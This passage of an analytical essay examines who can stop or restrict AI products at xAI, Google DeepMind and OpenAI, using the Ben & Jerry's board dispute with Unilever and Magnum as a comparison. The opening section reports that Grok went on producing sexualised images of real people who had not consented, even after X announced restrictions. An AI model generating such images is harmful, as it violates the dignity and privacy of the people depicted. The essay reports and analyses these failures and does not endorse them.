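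On 14 January California's attorney general announced another investigation. The same day, X's safety account said Grok would no longer edit pictures of real people to show them in revealing clothing for any user, paying or not. X also said it would block users from generating such images in places where they were illegal. Musk said he knew of "literally zero" naked images of minors made by Grok. His denial did not address the many complaints about images of people in underwear or swimwear.

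The fix was only partial. After the announcement, Reuters reporters tested Grok with photographs of themselves and colleagues, and said in many of the requests that the person had not consented. Grok produced sexualised images for 45 of the first 55 requests, and for 29 of 43 in a second round in late January. Public replies on X had improved more than the private tools. Satter and his colleagues reported in April that investigations in several countries were still open. SpaceX's June prospectus still lists a "Spicy" image mode among Grok's features and states that the mode carries a heightened risk of non-consensual imagery.

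### Why one restriction came faster

Both episodes happened under the same controlling owner, so ownership alone cannot explain the difference in speed. The July posts came from an error that embarrassed the company, and xAI lost little by silencing the account for a while. Restricting the image tools meant limiting a product that xAI was promoting and charging for.

Some evidence suggests that Musk resisted restrictions. CNN reported in January 2026, relying mainly on one anonymous source with knowledge of xAI, that he had long been unhappy about "over-censoring" in Grok and had objected to limits on its image generator at a meeting some weeks earlier. Several members of xAI's small safety team had recently left. Neither company has published a record of who ordered the restrictions or when, and staff may have made the July decision without him.

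The timing also suggests that outside pressure mattered in January. X first put the tool behind a paywall, and adopted broader limits only after two countries had blocked Grok and Britain had opened its investigation. X blocked some images only where they were illegal, which suggests that legal pressure shaped that part of the restriction. But public anger was growing at the same time, and its effect is hard to separate from that of the regulators.

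xAI was able to restrict Grok within hours, and neither episode shows anyone inside it forcing a restriction on an unwilling Musk. SpaceX's charter, which came later, makes that harder still. It would equally protect a decision by Musk to stop. He has warned about dangerous AI for years, and in March 2023 he signed an open letter calling for a six-month pause in training the most powerful systems. He founded xAI the same month.

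Outsiders can still hurt SpaceX's business. The company says in its prospectus that inquiries into misuse of Grok could lead to it losing access to some markets, as has happened before, and that Apple and Google could suspend its apps for breaking their rules. The direct legal bill looks manageable so far. According to Moneywise, SpaceX estimated its potential liability for pending matters, including the image investigations, at roughly $530 million, less than 1% of the roughly $86 billion it raised in the offering.

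Governments can also pressure Musk through his other businesses. In August 2024, before SpaceX owned X, Brazil's Supreme Court froze the local assets of Starlink, SpaceX's satellite internet service, over alleged violations by X. The court also banned X in Brazil. Musk had publicly defied its orders to block certain accounts, but within weeks X blocked them and paid its fines. The court let X return in October.

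## Ben and Jerry's and DeepMind: two subsidiaries that sought independence from their owners

At Meta and SpaceX, the person with the votes also runs the company. Two subsidiaries sought a different arrangement, in which the owner keeps the shares but an independent body makes certain decisions. Ben and Jerry's, an American ice cream maker, got this arrangement when the consumer goods group Unilever bought it in 2000. DeepMind, a London AI laboratory that Google bought in 2014, asked for such an arrangement for years but did not get it. Ben and Jerry's is relevant to AI because its board tested for more than two decades whether a body responsible for protecting a company's mission can overrule the owner.

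### How Unilever and the independent board divided power

*AI Corporate Governance and Ben & Jerry's Risk*, by two Harvard legal scholars, Fried and Reiter (2026), gives the fullest account of Unilever's purchase of Ben & Jerry's. Ben Cohen and Jerry Greenfield founded the company in Vermont in 1978 and kept control through dual-class shares after it went public in 1984. By 1999 the share price had fallen by almost half from its peak, which attracted buyers. Unilever became the only shareholder, but to close the deal it agreed to share power with a board it did not choose.

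That board had eleven seats. Unilever filled two of them, one with the subsidiary's chief executive. The other nine went to independent directors, who elected their own successors and could lose their seats only if a majority of them asked for it. Their powers covered three areas:

- **Social mission.** They had primary responsibility for preserving and extending the company's historical mission, which included sustainable farming and opposition to a growth hormone used on dairy cows. The company's articles called this mission "progressive" but also "nonpartisan".
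- **Brand.** They could block the chief executive from licensing or using the trademark in a way that a majority of the board reasonably judged to be inconsistent with the brand's integrity.
- **Philanthropy.** They decided how to divide the company's charitable giving. By 2025 its foundation was receiving about $5 million a year.

Unilever kept all other powers. It appointed the chief executive after consulting the board, and through the chief executive it controlled staff, contracts and spending. Vermont law permits this split because shareholders of a closely held company may agree to restrict the board's powers or abolish the board. The independent directors could therefore forbid some things, but everyone who would carry out their decisions worked for Unilever.

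Ben and Jerry's board and Unilever kept their disputes private for about twenty years. According to a complaint the board later filed against Unilever, the chief executive proposed closing a factory in Waterbury, Vermont, in 2008. The directors objected that this would devastate the local economy and contradict the social mission, and Unilever kept the factory open. If it did so because of their objection, the board once stopped its owner from doing something that mattered commercially, but Unilever may have had other reasons.

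### The 2021 decision and Unilever's way round it

Since the late 1980s an Israeli businessman, Avi Zinger, had held a licence to make and sell Ben and Jerry's ice cream in Israel and in the territories it controls beyond its 1967 borders. Around 2014, activists began pressing the board to end sales in those territories. In July 2020 the board told management to plan for ending them. A year later, over Unilever's objections, Ben and Jerry's announced that it would not renew Zinger's licence when it expired at the end of 2022.

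The directors did not even control the wording of the announcement. The chief executive, whom Unilever had appointed, added a promise to stay in Israel "through a different arrangement", and the directors told NBC that the statement did not reflect their position. Israeli law forbids sellers to discriminate by location, as Fried and Reiter note, so leaving the territories would probably have meant leaving Israel altogether.

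The announcement hurt Unilever. More than 30 American states had laws against investing in or doing business with companies that boycott Israel, and at least six of them ordered their pension funds to sell Unilever securities. The sales came to almost $1 billion, according to *Anthropic is about to sell a safety mission Wall Street can veto* (Gioino, 2026). Zinger sued in the United States, and Ben and Jerry's faced two class actions in Israel.

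Zinger could renew his licence only if Ben and Jerry's consented. In June 2022, Unilever settled his lawsuit by transferring the Israeli business to him outright, along with the Hebrew trademarks and the right to register Arabic ones, so he no longer needed a licence. He can now sell the ice cream in Israel and the territories indefinitely.

The directors sued within days, arguing that Unilever had no right to make the transfer without them. They settled in December 2022, and Zinger kept the business. In return Unilever promised two payments of $2.5 million to human rights and humanitarian groups, and agreed to buy almonds from a Palestinian cooperative. It later fixed the almond payments at $2 million a year for at least ten years.

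In another case, Unilever's shareholders sued it for failing to warn them about the board's 2020 resolution to stop sales. JTA's *Unilever wins pensioner shareholder case over Ben and Jerry's Israel boycott* reports that Judge Lorna Schofield ruled that Unilever had no duty to disclose the resolution, because Unilever kept operational control over whether to carry it out. By that reasoning, the board could pass the resolution but could not enforce it.

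### How a new owner emptied the board

The directors sued Unilever again in November 2024. They said it had blocked their chosen donations and their public statements about Gaza, and they later accused it of ousting a chief executive who supported Ben and Jerry's activism. Unilever denied censoring anyone and said the chief executive had resigned voluntarily. An arbitrator had already found that Unilever acted reasonably when it refused donations to the first groups the board's chair picked. In June 2025 Unilever stopped funding the Ben and Jerry's foundation, saying its trustees had resisted basic oversight.

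In December 2025 Unilever spun off its ice cream brands as the Magnum Ice Cream Company. Magnum immediately changed Ben and Jerry's bylaws to limit independent directors to nine years, counting the years they had already served. This disqualified the chair, Anuradha Mittal, and two others. Magnum told another three directors to complete training and sign what the board called an "allegiance pledge" or face removal, according to Insurance Journal's *Ben & Jerry's Board Says More Directors Face Removal* (2025). All three resigned instead. Bloomberg Law's *Ben & Jerry's Independent Directors Edged Out in Magnum Feud* (2026) reported that by late January only two of the eight directors remained, both linked to Magnum or Unilever.

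Under the company's articles, only the independent directors could remove one of their own. Magnum changed the rules on who was eligible to serve instead of using that procedure.

The directors asked a federal court in Manhattan to let them challenge this. In August 2026, Judge Kevin Castel dismissed seven of their ten claims and part of an eighth (Stempel, *Judge narrows Ben & Jerry's lawsuit accusing Unilever of silencing social activism*). He held that the merger agreement gave them no right to sue on the company's behalf, and called the board's powers "limited and outlined exhaustively" (quoted in DairyReporter, *Judge dismisses most of Ben & Jerry's claims against Unilever*, 2026). The former directors may still contest the new eligibility rules and pursue some missed payments. Magnum acknowledged that Castel had not ruled on the merits of those remaining claims (quoted in Mishra, *Magnum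 welcomes pruning of Ben & Jerry's lawsuit*, 2026).

The board's founders gave the directors duties to protect the mission and the brand. The ruling shows that the directors cannot enforce most of those duties in the company's name when the owner ignores them, a weakness the founders may not have foreseen.

Days later the company appointed three new independent directors. *Ben & Jerry's adds three board members to boost social mission* (Mirza, 2026) describes their backgrounds as including civil rights, economic equity and free speech. The company also signalled that it would replace the foundation. Cohen said in *Ben & Jerry's legacy hits bumpy patch with latest turn in corporate saga* (Wells-Spackman, 2026) that the appointments were improper and part of an attempt to undermine the mission's independence. A company spokeswoman replied that they gave Ben and Jerry's the governance the merger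 agreement called for. The new directors may act independently, but knowing how their predecessors left may discourage them from doing so.

Mittal has also sued for defamation, alleging that Unilever tried to "vilify, denigrate and intimidate" her into leaving, according to Bloomberg Law's *Former Ben & Jerry's Chair Sues Unilever for Defamation* (2026). Magnum, also a party to the dispute, has called her conduct as chair "abusive, discriminatory and unprofessional", according to Claims Journal's *Magnum Says Ben & Jerry's Chair Fostered Toxic Culture* (2026).

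### Can mission guardians do too much?

Critics of mission guardians usually expect them to do too little, gradually giving way because the company needs money and its founders and employees own shares. Fried and Reiter accept that this can happen but argue that guardians may also do too much. A company can tie a manager's pay to profit, but nobody has a comparable measure of how well a director serves society. If investors cannot dismiss the guardians either, nothing stops them from pursuing their own interpretation of the mission almost regardless of the consequences.

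The result may be what Fried and Reiter call "double trouble", in which guardians harm investors and also bring about the opposite of what they wanted. At Ben and Jerry's, a licence that was about to expire became permanent ownership. They see the same pattern in OpenAI's failed dismissal of Sam Altman in 2023. They prefer a clause like Anthropic's that lets investors remove guardians, though they concede that it makes guardians more likely to do too little.

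They also concede that harm to investors does not by itself mean failure. If guardians cost investors money but advance the mission, the arrangement may have worked as intended. An AI company's board that stops a dangerous model will often cost its investors a great deal of money. The case against guardians therefore depends on showing that their decisions backfire.

**Why Hershey and Novo Nordisk are different.** Two large companies seem to contradict the argument. A charitable trust holds about 80% of the votes in the American chocolate maker Hershey, and the trustees choose their own successors. A foundation similarly controls the Danish drug company Novo Nordisk. Both companies have outside investors, and neither has had a crisis like the one at Ben and Jerry's.

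Fried and Reiter reply that these guardians need their companies to make money. The Hershey trust supports a school, so its trustees have a duty to keep the chocolate business producing income, and would breach that duty by appointing directors who put other causes ahead of profit. Three of the Novo Nordisk Foundation's four objectives are to fund medical research, diabetes care in Danish hospitals, and scientific and humanitarian work, all of which require dividends. The fourth is to give the company a stable base, which the foundation can do by keeping control. A foundation whose mission is safe AI may have to give up profit to achieve it.

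The authors also set aside Patagonia, Bosch and Mozilla, because mission-driven bodies control them but they have no outside investors to harm.

The distinction is reasonable, but it leaves only three companies: Ben and Jerry's, OpenAI and Anthropic. Investors had no way to dismiss the guardians at just two of them, and both had a crisis. Two cases are very little evidence. Even if such arrangements failed only half the time, two chosen at random would both fail in one case out of four. Ben and Jerry's board had also worked tolerably well for two decades before 2021.

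The losses are also hard to attribute. The paper says that Unilever's stock lost almost $10 billion in value in a very short period around the announcement, but also that Unilever published disappointing results at about the same time. A news report it cites for the fall blamed rising commodity prices. Gioino gives a larger figure, $20–26 billion, but this covers several months, when many other things could have moved the stock. The paper also notes that Unilever's chief executive announced his retirement in 2022, but the Reuters headline in its footnotes linked this to a failed deal with the drug company GSK and the arrival of an activist investor. The pension funds' sales are better evidence of harm, because the states made them in direct response to the boycott.

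Fried discloses in the paper's first footnote that he was an expert witness in a private arbitration linked to a dispute the paper covers. The footnote does not name the dispute or the side that hired him. His involvement is a reason to look closely at the paper's judgments, though it does not undermine the basic chronology, much of which rests on court filings. The paper's claim that the Israeli decision fell outside Ben and Jerry's historical mission seems too strong. The paper describes that mission as focused exclusively on matters such as sustainability, philanthropy and opposition to certain ingredients, but the mission statement it quotes also includes the aim to "eliminate injustices in our local, national and international communities". The directors could plausibly have read that as covering the West Bank.

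It is also unclear whether the directors failed because they had too much power. Unilever defeated them by selling an asset when they had no power to block the sale, and Unilever's appointee edited their announcement. With a veto over the sale, they might have got their way, though at a still higher cost to Unilever. Fried and Reiter acknowledge in a footnote that the directors may have misunderstood the limits of their power or cared more about taking a stand than about succeeding.

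*Preserving Social Mission in Corporate Demergers* (Van den Hoek, 2025), a student note from New York University's law school, takes a more favourable view of the board. It finds that formal control, such as the right to fill a majority of seats, was "surprisingly resilient" in protecting the mission and far more effective than contractual promises. The record partly supports this. An ordinary subsidiary's directors would probably have been removed within a week of defying their only shareholder, whereas these directors kept their seats for more than four years and sued Unilever twice. But the note appeared in 2025, before the spin-off, after which Magnum emptied the board in less than two months.

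Those removals also cast doubt on the claim that the guardians answered to nobody. Fried and Reiter acknowledge this, but respond that the legality of the removals is still in dispute and that for four years everyone had behaved as if the owner could not dismiss the directors. If the courts uphold Magnum's new rules, the board will have been secure only as long as its owner chose not to rewrite the old ones. A body meant to stop an AI system would need protection against such rule changes as well as against dismissal.

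### DeepMind's bid for independence

DeepMind's founders wanted protection on a larger scale. Demis Hassabis, Shane Legg and Mustafa Suleyman started the laboratory in 2010 to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can match people at most intellectual work. They doubted that any single company should control AGI. But Google offered money and computing power they could not easily find elsewhere, and it bought DeepMind in January 2014 for a reported £400 million.

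Hal Hodson reported in 2019 in The Economist's magazine *1843* that, as part of DeepMind's sale to Google, the two companies had signed an Ethics and Safety Review Agreement, under which an ethics board would control any AGI that DeepMind created. Google did not publish the agreement or name the board's members, and later accounts differ on whether the board met once or never.

The founders then spent years negotiating for something firmer. According to reports in The Wall Street Journal and Business Insider in 2021, they considered several ideas:

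- DeepMind would become a "global interest company", a label of its own invention with no legal meaning, to signal that its work affected the whole world.
- In law it would be a company limited by guarantee, a British form that has no shareholders and that charities often use.
- Alphabet, the parent company that Google created in 2015, would keep paying for the research and receive an exclusive licence to use it, but not for weapons or surveillance.
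- A review board that included outsiders would oversee the work.

DeepMind's plan would have given it more independence than Ben and Jerry's had, because Alphabet would have had no shares to vote in the new DeepMind. Unilever owned all of Ben and Jerry's shares and could sell its assets, and Magnum could later rewrite its bylaws.

Alphabet would still have had plenty of influence, because DeepMind could not cover its own costs. The laboratory lost £477 million in 2019, and Alphabet's group wrote off £1.1 billion of its debts that year. An independent DeepMind could have refused to hand over a dangerous model, but Alphabet could then have threatened to cut off its money and computers. The licence would also have needed careful drafting, because once Google had a copy of a model on its own machines, DeepMind would have had to rely on the contract, and perhaps on a court, to make Google stop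 using it.

In April 2021 Hassabis told staff that the talks had ended without a deal. The Wall Street Journal, which broke the news the next month, reported that a board made up mostly of senior Google executives would review the ethics of DeepMind's work. Google gave no detailed public explanation for refusing, but the commercial reasons are easy to guess. It had covered years of DeepMind's losses, AI was becoming central to its products, and under the founders' plan it would have kept paying for technology that other people could forbid it to use.

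In February 2025 Google dropped a public pledge not to develop AI for weapons or for surveillance that violates international norms. Hassabis co-wrote the post announcing the change, which argued that democracies should lead in AI and that companies and governments should work together on national security. He may have changed his mind. But Google only had to edit its own principles to make the change. Under the proposed licence, it would have needed an outside party's agreement to allow those uses, a protection the founders gave up.

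### Who decides on releases at Google DeepMind

In April 2023 Google merged DeepMind with Google Brain, its other main AI laboratory, to form Google DeepMind. Hassabis runs it and reports to Sundar Pichai, the chief executive of both Google and Alphabet.

Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* defines "critical capability levels", at which a model could cause severe harm without extra safeguards. Staff test models for early signs that they are approaching such a level and then draw up a response. In the February 2025 version, the bodies that may review and approve this response include two Google DeepMind councils, one for AGI safety and one for responsibility and safety, and a Google compliance council. A model that has reached one of the levels can go on general release only after the appropriate body accepts its safety case, a structured argument that the remaining risk is acceptable.

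These councils can ordinarily hold a model back. Legg leads the one on AGI safety, and as a founder he has more influence than most safety staff. But the councils are made up of company insiders, and Google can rewrite the policy that gives them their authority. Pichai could presumably overrule them, and Alphabet's board could order a halt or dismiss him.

Shareholders elect that board every year, and Google's founders, Larry Page and Sergey Brin, have most of the votes. Alphabet's Class A shares carry one vote each, Class B shares carry ten, and Class C shares carry none. At the start of 2025, Page and Brin together had about 52% of the votes, nearly all through Class B shares that made up only about 6% of the company's stock. They gave up their executive posts in 2019 but remained directors, and Brin has since returned to work on Google's AI models.

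Acting together, Larry Page and Sergey Brin can replace the directors who supervise Pichai, so they can ultimately decide whether Google DeepMind halts a system. Unlike Zuckerberg or Musk, neither can do it alone, because each has only about a quarter of the votes. If they disagreed over a pause, the other shareholders, with about 48%, would hold the deciding votes.

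## OpenAI in November 2023: the dismissal that was reversed

OpenAI already had what DeepMind's founders spent years asking for, a board that the company's owners could not overrule. On 17 November 2023 the directors of the nonprofit that controlled OpenAI dismissed its chief executive, Sam Altman, and no shareholder had the votes to stop them. But he returned within five days, and three of the four directors who had removed him gave up their seats.

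### A board that investors could not replace

OpenAI started in 2015 as a nonprofit funded by donations. By 2019 its leaders had concluded that they could not compete without far more capital, so they created for-profit subsidiaries that could sell stakes to investors and grant them to employees. The nonprofit's board stayed in charge of the whole group.

*Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance*, a 2025 chapter in the *Harvard Law Review*, explains that a nonprofit has no shareholders, so its directors owe their duties to the charity's purposes and need not increase anyone's profits. Usually only a fellow director or the state attorney general can sue them for neglecting those duties. Investors in OpenAI's subsidiaries also accepted a cap on their returns of up to 100 times their investment. OpenAI's board had a stronger position than the independent directors at Ben and Jerry's because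 it chose the chief executive itself.

Microsoft, the largest investor, put in $13 billion without getting a board seat or a vote for directors, but it could block some decisions. GeekWire, which examined more than 200 court documents about the partnership, describes a 2019 memo under which "Major Decisions" needed approval from investors who had contributed most of the money. Microsoft had contributed 85%. These decisions included restructuring, mergers and dissolution, but GeekWire does not list the choice of chief executive among them. The directors could therefore fire Altman on their own, though they probably could not have dissolved the business without Microsoft's consent.

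### From the vote to Altman's return

The board had six members in November 2023. Altman, Greg Brockman (the company's president and the board's chair) and Ilya Sutskever (its chief scientist) worked at OpenAI. Adam D'Angelo, Tasha McCauley and Helen Toner were independent directors with no stake in the company. The independent directors held only half the seats, so they needed Sutskever's vote to remove Altman. Sutskever had been considering removing him for at least a year, according to the *Ilya Sutskever deposition transcript*, a partial record of his sworn testimony in October 2025. Removal had not seemed feasible to Sutskever until several directors left and most of those remaining were "not obviously friendly with Sam".

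On the evening of Thursday 16 November, the four directors told Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, that she would become interim chief executive. At noon the next day they told Altman he was dismissed, and they published the news immediately. Murati had told Microsoft 10 to 15 minutes before Altman found out. The directors also removed Brockman from the board. He and Jakub Pachocki, the head of research, quit the company within hours.

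By Saturday evening Microsoft's lawyers had prepared the papers for a new subsidiary that could employ Altman and his colleagues, and planned to file them when the state office opened on Monday. On Sunday the board replaced Murati with Emmett Shear, a co-founder of the video-streaming service Twitch. That night Microsoft's chief executive announced in *A statement from Microsoft Chairman and CEO Satya Nadella* (Nadella, 2023) that Altman and Brockman would join Microsoft "together with colleagues" to lead a new AI research team.

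The employees' letter followed on Monday. It accused the directors of lacking "competence, judgment and care for our mission and employees" and called on all of them to reinstate Altman and resign. Otherwise, the signatories might leave for Microsoft, which had promised every OpenAI employee a position, according to the South China Morning Post's *Nearly all OpenAI staff threaten to go to Microsoft unless board quits*. Engadget's *Most of OpenAI's staff threatens to quit unless the board resigns* (2023) reported about 500 signatures at first and more than 700 by the afternoon. By the end of the day, 747 of 770 employees (97%) had signed, according to The Irish Times' *OpenAI board stands firm in face of staff revolt* (2023), more than the nearly 670 that Fan and Nguyen give. Sutskever came to regret his part in the dismissal and voted to bring Altman back, which left three directors opposed.

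On Tuesday Altman negotiated with the old board over a new one while texting Microsoft's leaders about who should be on it. GeekWire's *Strong, strong no* names two candidates Nadella opposed: Diane Greene, who had run Google's cloud business, and Bing Gordon, a former Amazon director. Nadella later testified that he objected because they had ties to Microsoft's competitors. He also suggested Sue Desmond-Hellmann, a former head of the Gates Foundation, who joined the board the following March.

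Nadella testified that Altman had started these discussions and that the board could have ignored his suggestions. Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, thought Larry Summers, a former US treasury secretary, was "too risky" a choice, but Summers joined the board anyway. Still, Microsoft had no vote and was helping to screen the people who would oversee a charity in which it had invested billions.

Altman returned as chief executive late on Tuesday. The new board consisted of D'Angelo, Summers and Bret Taylor, a technology executive, who became chair. Sutskever, Toner and McCauley left the board, and Microsoft would now have a non-voting observer on it. In a message to staff that OpenAI published, Altman thanked Microsoft and wrote that the company had not lost a single employee. He regained his board seat in March 2024.

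### Why the directors dismissed Altman

In their announcement, which is still on OpenAI's website (OpenAI, 2023), the directors accused Altman of hindering the board's work by not being "consistently candid" with it. They gave no examples. Many people assumed at the time that some dangerous advance in the technology had alarmed the directors.

The new board commissioned a review from the law firm WilmerHale, which conducted dozens of interviews and examined more than 30,000 documents. According to the summary that OpenAI released in March 2024, the dismissal resulted from a loss of trust between the directors and Altman, not from concerns about product safety or security, the pace of development, the company's finances, or what it had told investors and customers. WilmerHale concluded that the directors had described their reasons accurately and acted within their discretion, but that Altman's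 conduct did not require them to remove him.

OpenAI never published the full report, as OODA Loop's *Sam Altman rejoins OpenAI board of directors* (2024) noted. Taylor and Summers oversaw the review. Altman had proposed both as directors while negotiating his return, which was awkward for an inquiry into his dismissal. However, Smith had warned Altman that Summers was unpredictable and would be deciding his future, and Sutskever testified that he had no reason to doubt either man's independence.

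Much of the detail has since emerged in sworn evidence, mostly from a lawsuit by Elon Musk, a co-founder of OpenAI who left its board in 2018 and accused the company of abandoning its charitable mission. At the independent directors' request, Sutskever had written a 52-page memo whose first page accused Altman of "a consistent pattern of lying" and of setting executives against one another. He sent it by disappearing email and did not show it to Altman because he thought Altman "would just find a way to make" the discussions about his removal "disappear". Sutskever had little to gain from this testimony. Reuters' *Ex-OpenAI exec Sutskever says he spent a year gathering proof* (2026) reports that his stake in OpenAI was worth about $7 billion at the time of the trial in May 2026.

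Murati made a similar complaint. She testified that Altman would tell one person one thing and another person "completely the opposite" (Khaleej Times, *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos,' distrust*, 2026). McCauley spoke of lies and resistance to oversight, according to The Mendocino Voice (2026). She and Toner had learned of ChatGPT's release in November 2022 from screenshots on social media. Altman said that the board had discussed a chat product for months and that ChatGPT was a "research preview" built on existing technology.

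Altman denied the main charge, testifying that "I was not trying to deceive the board" and blaming misunderstandings (ABC7 News, *Musk v. Altman live updates*). Two days after the dismissal, Microsoft's technology chief, Kevin Scott, had given colleagues another explanation. He wrote in an email that Sutskever had been "increasingly at odds with his boss" (reproduced in part in Internal Tech Emails, 2026, *The fate of civilization is at stake*). The two accounts are compatible, since Sutskever could have resented Altman and also believed that he lied.

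At trial, the jury rejected Musk's claims because he had sued too late, and it did not rule on their merits, according to Goldman (2026), *Jury rules against Elon Musk in $150 billion lawsuit against OpenAI*.

One episode involved safety. Murati testified that Altman had told her, wrongly, that OpenAI's lawyers had cleared a new model to skip review by an internal safety board, according to Futurism's *Under Oath*. Sutskever's memo described what seems to be the same episode, involving GPT-4 Turbo. But he had heard about it from Murati, and he admitted in his deposition that he did not know whether the model had gone through the review. David Schizer, a former dean of Columbia Law School whom Musk's side paid as an expert, told the jury that a nonprofit board could not tolerate such conduct even if the model turned out to be safe.

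Schizer's point helps explain how a dispute about honesty could matter for safety even if it was not about a particular danger. Directors who meet a few times a year depend on the chief executive to tell them what the company is about to release and who has checked it. If they cannot rely on those reports, they may not learn of a dangerous model in time to stop it. McCauley also testified that she doubted the nonprofit was really overseeing the business at a time when the stakes for AI safety were rising.

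Still, the directors used their power to dismiss an executive, not to pause, restrict or withdraw a model, and staff might respond differently to a stop order. Engineers could examine the evidence that a model was dangerous, whereas most employees could not judge whether Altman had misled the board. A stop order would also leave a popular chief executive in his job if he obeyed it. If he refused, the board would have to dismiss him and would then face much the same situation as in November 2023.

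### Why the legal power was not enough

The directors could choose who ran OpenAI but could not make employees stay. If one researcher resigns in protest, the company can usually carry on, and the researcher has to find another job. Microsoft's promise to hire everyone removed most of that risk, because employees no longer had to wonder whether colleagues would follow or who would hire them.

Microsoft was prepared to pay to absorb the OpenAI team. Nadella confirmed in a deposition that the company had estimated the cost at roughly $25 billion, or more than $30 million for each of the 770 employees, which was enough to match their pay and unvested shares. He said that hiring them was not his preference, but that the worst outcome would have been for them all to join a competitor. At the trial he said, "We wanted to hang on to the band", as quoted in Courthouse News' *Microsoft CEO calls OpenAI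 ‘amateur city’ in Musk-Altman feud*.

Employees also had money at stake. When the board fired Altman, OpenAI was weeks from completing a sale in which investors led by the venture capital firm Thrive Capital would buy shares from staff at a valuation of $86 billion, nearly three times the $29 billion of the previous sale. Clark, Holmes and Victor reported in *OpenAI’s $86 Billion Share Sale in Jeopardy Following Altman Firing* that the deal was now in doubt. After Altman returned, Heeter and Clark reported in *Thrive-Led OpenAI Tender to Continue After Altman Returns* that the sale would go ahead and would total up to $1 billion, possibly more. If current employees had sold $1 billion of shares, they would have received an average of $1.3 million each. Gulf News reported that the sale eventually closed at the same valuation.

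These sums do not prove that employees signed for the money. According to a trial report carried by SarkariForms, Rosie Campbell, who worked on AI safety at OpenAI, told the jury she signed because she feared the staff would otherwise end up at Microsoft, which she expected to care even less about safety. Others may have signed out of loyalty to Altman, or because nearly everyone around them had. Sutskever voted for the dismissal despite his large stake, and testified that he was not worried about losing it that weekend.

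Microsoft also had leverage over OpenAI because OpenAI trained and ran its models on Microsoft's computers. Altman had once told an interviewer that losing access to those computers would leave OpenAI's work effectively paralysed. Microsoft, however, could keep using what OpenAI had already built. On the day of the dismissal, Nadella assured customers that Microsoft had a long-term agreement giving it "full access to everything we need" for its AI products.

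That access made it less effective for the directors to let OpenAI collapse, the most drastic option they had. At a meeting after the dismissal, executives warned that OpenAI would be destroyed if Altman did not return, and that this would be inconsistent with its mission. Sutskever recalled Toner replying, in effect, that it would be consistent. He testified that he could imagine agreeing in extreme circumstances, but that these were not such circumstances. If OpenAI had collapsed, most of its researchers would probably have continued their work at Microsoft, with access to much of the same technology, and OpenAI's nonprofit board would have had no authority over them.

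### "Amoral drift" or an unprepared board?

The *Harvard Law Review* chapter treats the reversal as a sign of a general tendency it calls "amoral drift", a term borrowed from the economists Oliver Hart and Luigi Zingales, who used it for the way public companies shed their social commitments. For example, a bidder may offer a high price for a company and plan to raise profits by polluting more. A small shareholder who dislikes pollution knows that one vote will hardly affect the result, so feels little responsibility and takes the money. Managers who want to keep control anticipate such bids and adopt the dirtier strategy themselves.

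OpenAI had no ordinary shareholders to start this process, but the chapter argues that the company had created a stronger source of pressure. Employees and Microsoft were "superstakeholders", people and firms who stood to gain from the company's growth and supplied things it needed to operate. An investor who dislikes a board's decision can sell, but OpenAI's researchers could take their skills elsewhere, and Microsoft controlled the computers. By this account, OpenAI protected its board from shareholders and then gave the same profit motive to those best placed to bring the company down. The ceiling on returns did little to weaken that motive. Microsoft's finance chief, Amy Hood, said in 2019 that the ceiling was larger than 90% of public companies and probably not "terribly constraining".

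The chapter describes its account of the events as speculative, and the account doesn't fully fit the later evidence on motive. If the directors fired Altman because they did not trust him, rather than to slow development or make it safer, his return was not a straightforward victory of profit over the mission. But the leverage would have been just as great in a dispute about safety, and probably greater if the board had proposed to give up a profitable product.

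A less sweeping explanation is that the directors handled the dismissal badly. WilmerHale found that they acted hastily, without warning important partners, making a full inquiry or giving Altman a chance to respond. It also found that they did not expect to destabilise the company. Sutskever testified that the process was rushed because the board was inexperienced, and that he had not expected employees to "feel strongly either way". Much of his evidence came from Murati, and he had not checked it with the other people it concerned. Nadella called the affair "amateur city" and said he never got a specific explanation beyond the public statement. The board also gave employees only one vague sentence to explain the dismissal.

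The directors had some reason to act in secret, since Altman might have found out and organised against them before the vote if they had consulted Microsoft or questioned a dozen employees. But this did not require them to say so little afterwards. They lost the support of people whose experiences formed part of their case. Murati had supplied most of the screenshots in Sutskever's memo, yet by Monday she was publicly siding with the staff. The memo described Altman telling Pachocki and Sutskever conflicting things about how the company would be run, yet Pachocki resigned in protest on the day Altman was fired.

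Better preparation would probably have kept some of these people on the board's side. It is harder to say whether it would have kept enough of them, because a share sale was pending and Microsoft was ready to hire everyone. Campbell's testimony gives some support to Fried and Reiter's view that the dismissal backfired. She was concerned that the new directors lacked their predecessors' experience in safety, and during 2024 OpenAI disbanded two teams that worked on long-term risks. But the review's findings make it less clear that the old directors were trying to change the company's approach to safety.

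The directors looked for another way to keep OpenAI running only after they had fired Altman. That weekend they held a call with Anthropic's leaders about a merger in which Anthropic would take over OpenAI's leadership. Sutskever opposed the idea and recalled that the other directors were more supportive, Toner most of all. Toner has publicly called this account false, according to the Marketing AI Institute, and denies having arranged the call. Sutskever said the talks ended almost at once because Anthropic raised practical obstacles. He did not know what they were, but the board would presumably have needed Microsoft's consent, because Microsoft's approval rights covered mergers.

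## OpenAI since 2025: a nonprofit committee that can halt releases

The directors who dismissed Sam Altman in 2023 had authority over all of OpenAI but never used it to halt a model. Today the Safety and Security Committee (SSC), a small committee of OpenAI's nonprofit parent, has the specific power to hold back a model even if the chief executive and the investors want to release it. The parent, now called the OpenAI Foundation, controls OpenAI Group PBC, the public benefit corporation that builds and sells the models. The SSC's chair has testified that the committee formally asked for a delay twice.

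### How two attorneys general changed the plan

OpenAI first proposed ending the nonprofit's role in the business. Under its December 2024 plan, a public benefit corporation would run the company, and the nonprofit would fund charitable work in fields such as health care, education and science.

The attorneys general of Delaware, where OpenAI is incorporated, and California, where it is headquartered, could object because they supervise charities. Under Delaware law the attorney general represents a charity's beneficiaries, here "all of humanity", according to the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025). Delaware's attorney general, Kathy Jennings, opened her review in October 2024 and hired her own lawyers and financial adviser. After she and California's Rob Bonta pressed OpenAI, it said in May 2025 that the nonprofit would stay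 in control.

Both officials let the revised plan go ahead in late October 2025, on conditions. The California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025) is a signed agreement that neither side can end alone, and disputes about it go to a San Francisco court. Senior company staff must be available to meet the attorney general's office every quarter, and a committee of the Foundation's board must be available twice a year. The agreement gives OpenAI a public enforcer that an ordinary Delaware public benefit corporation lacks, since normally only shareholders can sue over how directors balance competing interests.

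The restructuring also ended the cap on investors' returns. The nonprofit gave up its right to all profits above the cap in exchange for a stake then worth some $130 billion, about 26% of the company. It also got a warrant that entitles it to more shares if the stock rises at least tenfold within 15 years. Microsoft holds about 27% of the company, as Fortune (2026) reported.

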